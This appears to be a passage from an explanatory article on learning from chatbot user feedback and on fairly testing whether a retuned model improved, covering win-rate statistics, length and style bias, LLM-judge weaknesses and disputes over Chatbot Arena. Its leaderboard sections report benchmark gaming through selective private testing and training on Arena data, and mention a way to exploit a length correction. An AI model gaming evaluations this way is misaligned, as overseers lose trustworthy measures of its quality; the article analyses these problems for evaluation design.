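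Kongsilp then built a reader that first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. It misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. Those four then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. The stricter reader accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the true-outcome judge. Having so few lessons may have caused the decline, but Kongsilp didn't test this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

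Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, the share of failures among the lessons correlated at −0.81 with the final score. This overstates how much bad lessons matter, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures, which then become its lessons. The correlation also comes mostly from differences between judges. When the model judged itself, the share of failures predicted the final score only weakly.

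The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the runs started from about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reaction reader, seven learned from at least one failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less. None of the other 13 scored that low.

A final experiment used τ²-bench, a simulated customer service desk where the model changes bookings and orders in a database. The customers couldn't see the database, so they often thanked the model for work it had done wrongly. The tenant who copied the email and left was in the same position. The reader interpreted the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of its lessons still came from failed tasks. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of the two models fell from 23% to 4%.

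Even when true outcomes were used to select only successful attempts for training, the larger model's overall score fell from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of its training examples came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on phone support, which it never trained on, fell from 32% to 10%. With three runs for each judge, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance, and Kongsilp had no runs without training for comparison. But the pattern suggests that training only on successes could narrow a model towards the tasks it already does well.

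These results probably exaggerate the danger for a large chatbot. The models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and all the customers were simulated. In the shop, the model mainly learned to complete a purchase at all, so a "collapse" meant that it had stopped buying. The comparison between judges isn't perfectly fair, since every judge except the true outcome also triggered second attempts and some DPO training. Each night's training continued from the last adapter and reused only recent lessons, the two choices that worked worst for Wolf and colleagues.

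An ordinary release test would have caught the overnight collapses. The gradual decline would be easier to miss, because those four runs lost less than one point a day on average, too little to detect on a test of 50 tasks. A company that compares each version only with its predecessor could miss the same kind of decline. Including a fixed older version in every test would reveal it.

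## Whether a higher win rate means a better model

Comparing a new model with a fixed older version can reveal a slow decline only if the comparison is sound. Suppose a company retunes its chatbot on low-rated answers, including the tenant's, and reviewers then prefer the new model's answers 60% of the time. The new model may be better, but the result could also come from chance if the test is small, from longer answers, or from reviewers' habit of choosing the answer on the left. Almost any retuning on recent conversations might also have produced it, even if the low ratings contained no useful information.

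### Designing a fair comparison

The test should use held-out prompts from held-out users, as InstructGPT's did. Some overlap with the training data remains, because different people often ask the same thing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 197,000 single-turn conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. Removing repeated prompts shrank the monthly collections by an average of 20%, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Engineers also need to remove test prompts that closely match anything in the training data.

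The old and retuned models should both write new answers to the test prompts, and reviewers should judge each pair of answers together. The old model's earlier scores are a poor baseline because the reviewers, their instructions or their standards may have changed. Reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, and a program should randomly choose which answer appears on the left. If reviewers who see no difference pick the left-hand answer 60% of the time, a new model that always appears on the left will win 60% of those comparisons without being any better.

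In May 2026, Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, began counting votes from comparisons placed inside ordinary chats and found a bias towards the left-hand answer, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Models also had an advantage if their developer had made the model that wrote the earlier turns. Tests on logged conversations could similarly favor the old model because it wrote the earlier replies, so engineers should report results for opening prompts separately.

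Even loading time can affect votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking in which people compare two answers during their own conversations. They tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the delay as a sign of careful thought. A company can avoid this bias by waiting until both answers are complete before showing either.

Reviewers should be able to declare a tie, and the company should report how often they do. Suppose reviewers prefer the new model in 400 of 1,000 comparisons, the old one in 300, and neither in 300. The win rate is 40% if ties count as losses, 55% if they count as half a win each, and 57% if the company leaves them out. Scale AI's users can also choose "both good" or "both bad". A reviewer who looked up the 14-day law could mark both of the tenant's emails as bad, which a forced choice doesn't allow.

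A fair comparison between the old and new models still doesn't show what caused the difference. The new model has had extra training on recent prompts, perhaps with replacement answers from a stronger model, and any of this might have helped. To isolate the value of the low ratings, engineers can retune a second copy of the old model on the same number of randomly chosen answers, using the same rewriting method and settings. If the model retuned on low-rated answers beats the old one 60% of the time and this control model does so 58% of the time, the ratings contributed little.

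OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) describes an early experiment with a similar control. Researchers wrote 80 question-and-answer texts that expressed chosen values on sensitive topics, such as health and injustice. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on these texts and control models on a dataset of similar size and writing style. For each model size, they collected three answers to each of 40 prompts, and three people rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position. The models trained on the chosen values scored highest, and the effect grew with model size. The values themselves must have made a difference, because the control models were also trained on a similar amount of well-written text.

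OpenAI's control dataset wasn't a random sample of real answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing answers by rating helps. OpenAI also used evaluations to update the values dataset as needed, so the test wasn't fully separate from the training.

### Chance, reviewer error and regression to the mean

Every win rate has a margin of error. If a model wins a share p of n independent comparisons, the 95% interval is approximately

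p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the new model wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 50% to 70%, so the two models could be equally good. If it wins 600 of 1,000, the interval is 57% to 63%. Detecting a small improvement takes many more comparisons. Before the launch of Meta's AI characters, reviewers preferred each version to the previous one at most 52.5% of the time. A company needs about 4,900 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 52% from an even split.

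The comparisons also have to be independent. If 1,000 comparisons come from 100 users with ten prompts each, and results for the same user have a correlation of 0.2, they provide only as much information as about 360 independent comparisons. The interval around 60% then widens to between 55% and 65%. Public rankings have similar uncertainty, and Arena now shows the best and worst rank each model could have, given all the models' confidence intervals.

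Random mistakes by reviewers make a real difference look smaller. Suppose the new answer is truly better in 70% of comparisons, and reviewers choose correctly 75% of the time whichever answer is better. The measured win rate will be

0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60

Collecting more comparisons will narrow the interval around the measured win rate of 60% but won't move that rate closer to the true rate of 70%. Taking the majority verdict of three reviewers would help if their mistakes were independent. The majority would then be right 84% of the time, and the measured win rate would rise to 64%.

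Mistakes that favor one model are worse because they can create a difference where none exists. Suppose the two models are equally good, each giving the better answer half the time, but the new one writes longer answers and reviewers like length. Reviewers choose correctly 90% of the time when the new model's answer is better, but only 60% of the time when the old model's is. The new model will win 65% of comparisons (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4). Taking the majority vote of three reviewers with the same preference would raise this to 66%, so the result would look more reliable but be slightly further from the correct 50%.

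A company that tests its new model on prompts whose old answers got low ratings can mistake regression to the mean for improvement. Suppose ratings average 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half of the variation comes from lasting differences between answers and half from chance, such as how strict the reviewer was. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the lowest tenth will average about 1.75. If new reviewers rated those same answers, the average would rise to about 2.6, because only half of the gap from the overall average would remain.

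The rise is larger if the old model answers the prompts again, because some of its bad answers were unlucky attempts at prompts it can usually handle. If lasting differences between prompts account for only 30% of the variation in ratings, the unchanged model's new answers will average about 3.0. A retuned model that scores 3.1 on these prompts has therefore improved by about 0.1, not by the 1.35 implied by the original ratings.

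### Length and style

Voters on public sites tend to prefer longer answers. In Scale AI's data, answers that were 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, while those that were 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that models trained to predict preferences also favor lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that biasing less than 1% of the data is enough to introduce a significant bias.

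Style control tries to separate these effects from the quality of the content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the group that then ran Chatbot Arena did this. Its ordinary ranking fits the Bradley–Terry formula to visitors' votes, giving each model a score s. Style control adds a term for each feature of style. With length alone, the formula is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ × z)

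Here z is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by their combined length and then scaled. An answer of 40 tokens therefore counts as much longer than one of 20, while an answer of 520 tokens counts as about the same length as one of 500. The number γ measures how strongly length affects votes, and the program estimates it from the same votes it uses to estimate the models' scores.

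LMSYS also included the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The coefficient for length was 0.249, and none of the others exceeded 0.031. If z is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the time. If it instead had one standard deviation more lists, it would win about 51% of the time.

The correction moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emotional tone and the number of emojis. This is relevant to models trained on user reactions, since training Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions mainly made it more cheerful.

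LLM judges also tend to favor longer answers. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a baseline model's on 805 prompts, and the baseline is also GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula to the judge's choices with separate terms for the models, the difference in length and the difficulty of each prompt. They then set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate if both answers were equally long.

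To test the correction, the researchers instructed models to be brief or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, these figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. A company could therefore have gained 14 points on the original test by adding one sentence to the prompt, without retuning the model.

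A company could exploit the correction by cutting short the answers its model was worst at, since the formula might attribute their low scores to length and compensate for it. Dubois and colleagues limited this by restricting how much of the result the formula could attribute to length.

A more basic difficulty is that longer answers are sometimes better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu et al., 2025) found that length affects judgments because longer answers contain more information, and proposed comparing answers of similar length. If the retuned model adds a sentence to the tenant's email giving the correct rule on deposits, the email becomes both longer and better, and style control may remove some of the credit for the improvement. LMSYS acknowledged this limitation and said it hoped to run randomized trials. A company can report both the raw and the corrected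 win rates, and should be cautious if only one shows an improvement.

Correcting for style doesn't make voters better at spotting errors. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities significantly improved LLM judges' evaluations but not crowdworkers'.

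### Selective testing in Chatbot Arena

A company can also get a misleading win rate by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Suppose engineers train 20 versions that are all exactly as good as the old model, and test each against it in 100 comparisons. The highest win rate among the 20 will be about 59% on average. If the engineers retested that version on new comparisons, its expected win rate would be 50%.

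Singh and colleagues argue that Chatbot Arena let companies test several versions of a model privately and publish a score only for the one they released. In comparisons from January to March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4.

To see how much such testing could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 17-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 52% and a 38-point lead to about 55%.

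Arena replied that the identical copies' scores agreed within their margins of error of about 20 points either way. It estimated that picking the best of 50 private versions, after 3,000 votes, inflates a score by about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains from a simulation, but Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores between versions arbitrarily. Their paper also reports these gains inconsistently, with about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

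The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Arena's 11 points come from luck and disappear with new votes. In the simulation, voters also have real preferences among the versions, so picking the best one brings a lasting gain. Arena considers any such gain a real improvement in the model. That is true only if voters' preferences track quality, which can't be tested by collecting more votes of the same kind.

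Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on Arena data. They fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU, general knowledge |
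|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge slightly declined. The researchers call this overfitting, meaning that the model adapted to one test at the expense of broader quality. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would climb the live ranking. Part of the gain could also be real, since training on open-ended requests may help a model answer them better. That would benefit a company whose users resemble Arena's visitors, but it wouldn't show that the model had improved for anyone else.

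In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that the version of Llama 4 Arena tested was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly available version to its ranking. Both sides in the wider dispute have a stake in it. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

Arena's policy as of April 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several private versions of a model. But since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until it receives enough new votes after release. A company that retunes its own model can similarly retest the chosen version on new prompts before reporting its win rate.

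Changes in what people ask can also distort comparisons over time. On Chatbot Arena, the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues found that removing one halfway through, while the mix of tasks was changing, produced a completely different ranking. Adding up a model's gains from version to version has a similar problem, because each gain is measured on a different mix of prompts.

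### Are complaints too noisy, or are the judges missing the improvement?

Researchers often use LLM judges to test whether retuning has worked, because the judges are cheap. The judges' weaknesses are central to a dispute about whether users' complaints are too noisy to learn from.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful beyond showing that the user was dissatisfied. They collected requests whose answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o mini answer them again, either from the request alone or with the old answer and the complaint as well. They then fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 answers of each kind. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on GPT-4o mini's answers to 20,000 randomly chosen requests. The table gives the results for WildChat conversations. GPT-4 graded both tests.

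| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, using the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, but the worst WildBench scores of the three kinds of training. WildBench consists of longer requests from real users. Mistral's score there rose from −19.0 to 31.8 when the training used the complaints, but it rose to 56.2 in the control, which used random requests. Mistral therefore gained mainly from imitating a stronger model, and using the complaints reduced the benefit. Without the control, the rise to 31.8 would look like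 strong evidence for learning from complaints.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already specific, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the requests less closely. The program that searched the logs for feedback may also have added some of the noise. In conversations that the researchers had fully labeled by hand, it found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

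A second experiment suggests that win rates also depend on whether the judge is shown what the user wanted. Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare the two kinds of new answer directly. When given only the original WildChat request, the model scored the answer that used the complaint higher 9% of the time. When also given the complaint, it did so 44% of the time.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that this kind of grading has hidden the value of complaints. On real conversations, their stronger model fixed more faults with the complaint than without it (89% against 70%), according to an LLM that scored the revisions. The researchers then selected the cases in which only the revision made with the complaint fixed the fault. A good judge should nearly always prefer the fixed answer in these cases, but the judge they used, Gemini 3.1 Pro, often didn't.

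| Source of the fault | Model that wrote the revisions | Decisive cases | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by the researchers | Stronger | 205 | 55% |
| Planted by the researchers | Weaker | 574 | 81% |
| Real user complaints | Stronger | 215 | 34% |
| Real user complaints | Weaker | 274 | 54% |

The planted faults included swapping a cause with its effect and deleting an essential detail. When an original answer and its copy differed only in the planted fault, the judge chose the original at least 96% of the time. It did much worse on the revisions, partly because the decisive cases contained the faults hardest for models to detect, and partly because the answers now differed in other ways. Revisions made without the complaint changed the style more, and the judge seemed to favor style changes over corrections to the content.

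Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a model is worse at judging fixes for faults that it struggles to fix on its own. They had the stronger revising model judge decisive cases from the weaker one. It chose the fixed answer 88% of the time when it could have fixed the fault without the user's complaint, but only 72% of the time when it had needed the complaint. An LLM judge is therefore least reliable on the faults that a company most needs users to report.

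The evidence from planted faults is fairly strong. Human annotators agreed with the LLM that scored the revisions at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. For real complaints, kappa was only 0.24, based on 63 examples. If the humans and the LLM each judged 60% of the revisions to be fixed, that kappa would mean they agreed on about 63% of them, compared with 52% by chance.

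Such weak agreement casts doubt on both the 89% and the 34%. The LLM that scored the revisions had the complaint in its prompt, so it may have favored answers that addressed the complaint conspicuously. Some of the 215 cases counted as decisive probably weren't, and selecting them with a noisy score exaggerates the difference between the two answers, as happens when a company selects low-rated answers. The judge that compared the answers didn't have the complaint in its prompt, so it may sometimes have been right to prefer the one that better suited the original request. The 34% shows that the two automated measures disagree, but it doesn't show how often the judge was wrong.

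Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so they haven't shown that retuning on complaints would have beaten Liu and colleagues' control under better grading. Most likely, complaints contain useful information and LLM judges without access to them undervalue it. The users who complained could have judged whether a revision gave them what they wanted, but neither study could ask them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having other people compare the revisions and found it very difficult because the answers were long and covered many subjects.

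A company can test its LLM judge by planting known errors. It could take good emails to landlords, replace the real law cited in each with an invented one, and have another model polish the style of the faulty versions. If the judge often picks the faulty versions over the originals, its win rates are a poor measure of accuracy.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

An A/B test doesn't need a judge, but the company still has to choose which user behavior to measure, and a poor choice can favor the worse model no matter how many users take part.

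Arena had this problem with Agent Arena, a ranking it launched in June 2026 that uses behavior such as retries and file downloads. One of its measures gave a model credit for fixing a mistake right after the user pointed it out. Models that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and a model that was right the first time earned none. In September 2026, Arena changed the measure so that models also earn credit for getting things right without correction.

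Users' behavior can't reveal problems that users don't notice or that they enjoy, which is why good A/B results didn't prevent the failed GPT-4o update. Finding those problems takes factual checks and expert review, but both can miss rare problems when they cover only a sample of answers. If experts read 300 randomly chosen answers and find none that are dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 dangerous answers per million.

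| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate in blind comparisons | Which model's answers people prefer on the same prompts | Errors that the judges can't detect, and faults that both answers share, such as the 14-day law |
| A/B test | How the new model changes what users do, including those who never rate an answer | Harm that users don't notice or enjoy, effects that appear after the test ends, and the reasons for a change |
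| Factual checks | Whether particular claims are true, and whether retuning has damaged the model's knowledge | Tone, usefulness, and questions with no single correct answer |
| Expert review | Serious faults that only trained people recognize | Rare failures absent from the sample, what the user wanted, and mistakes or values that the experts share |
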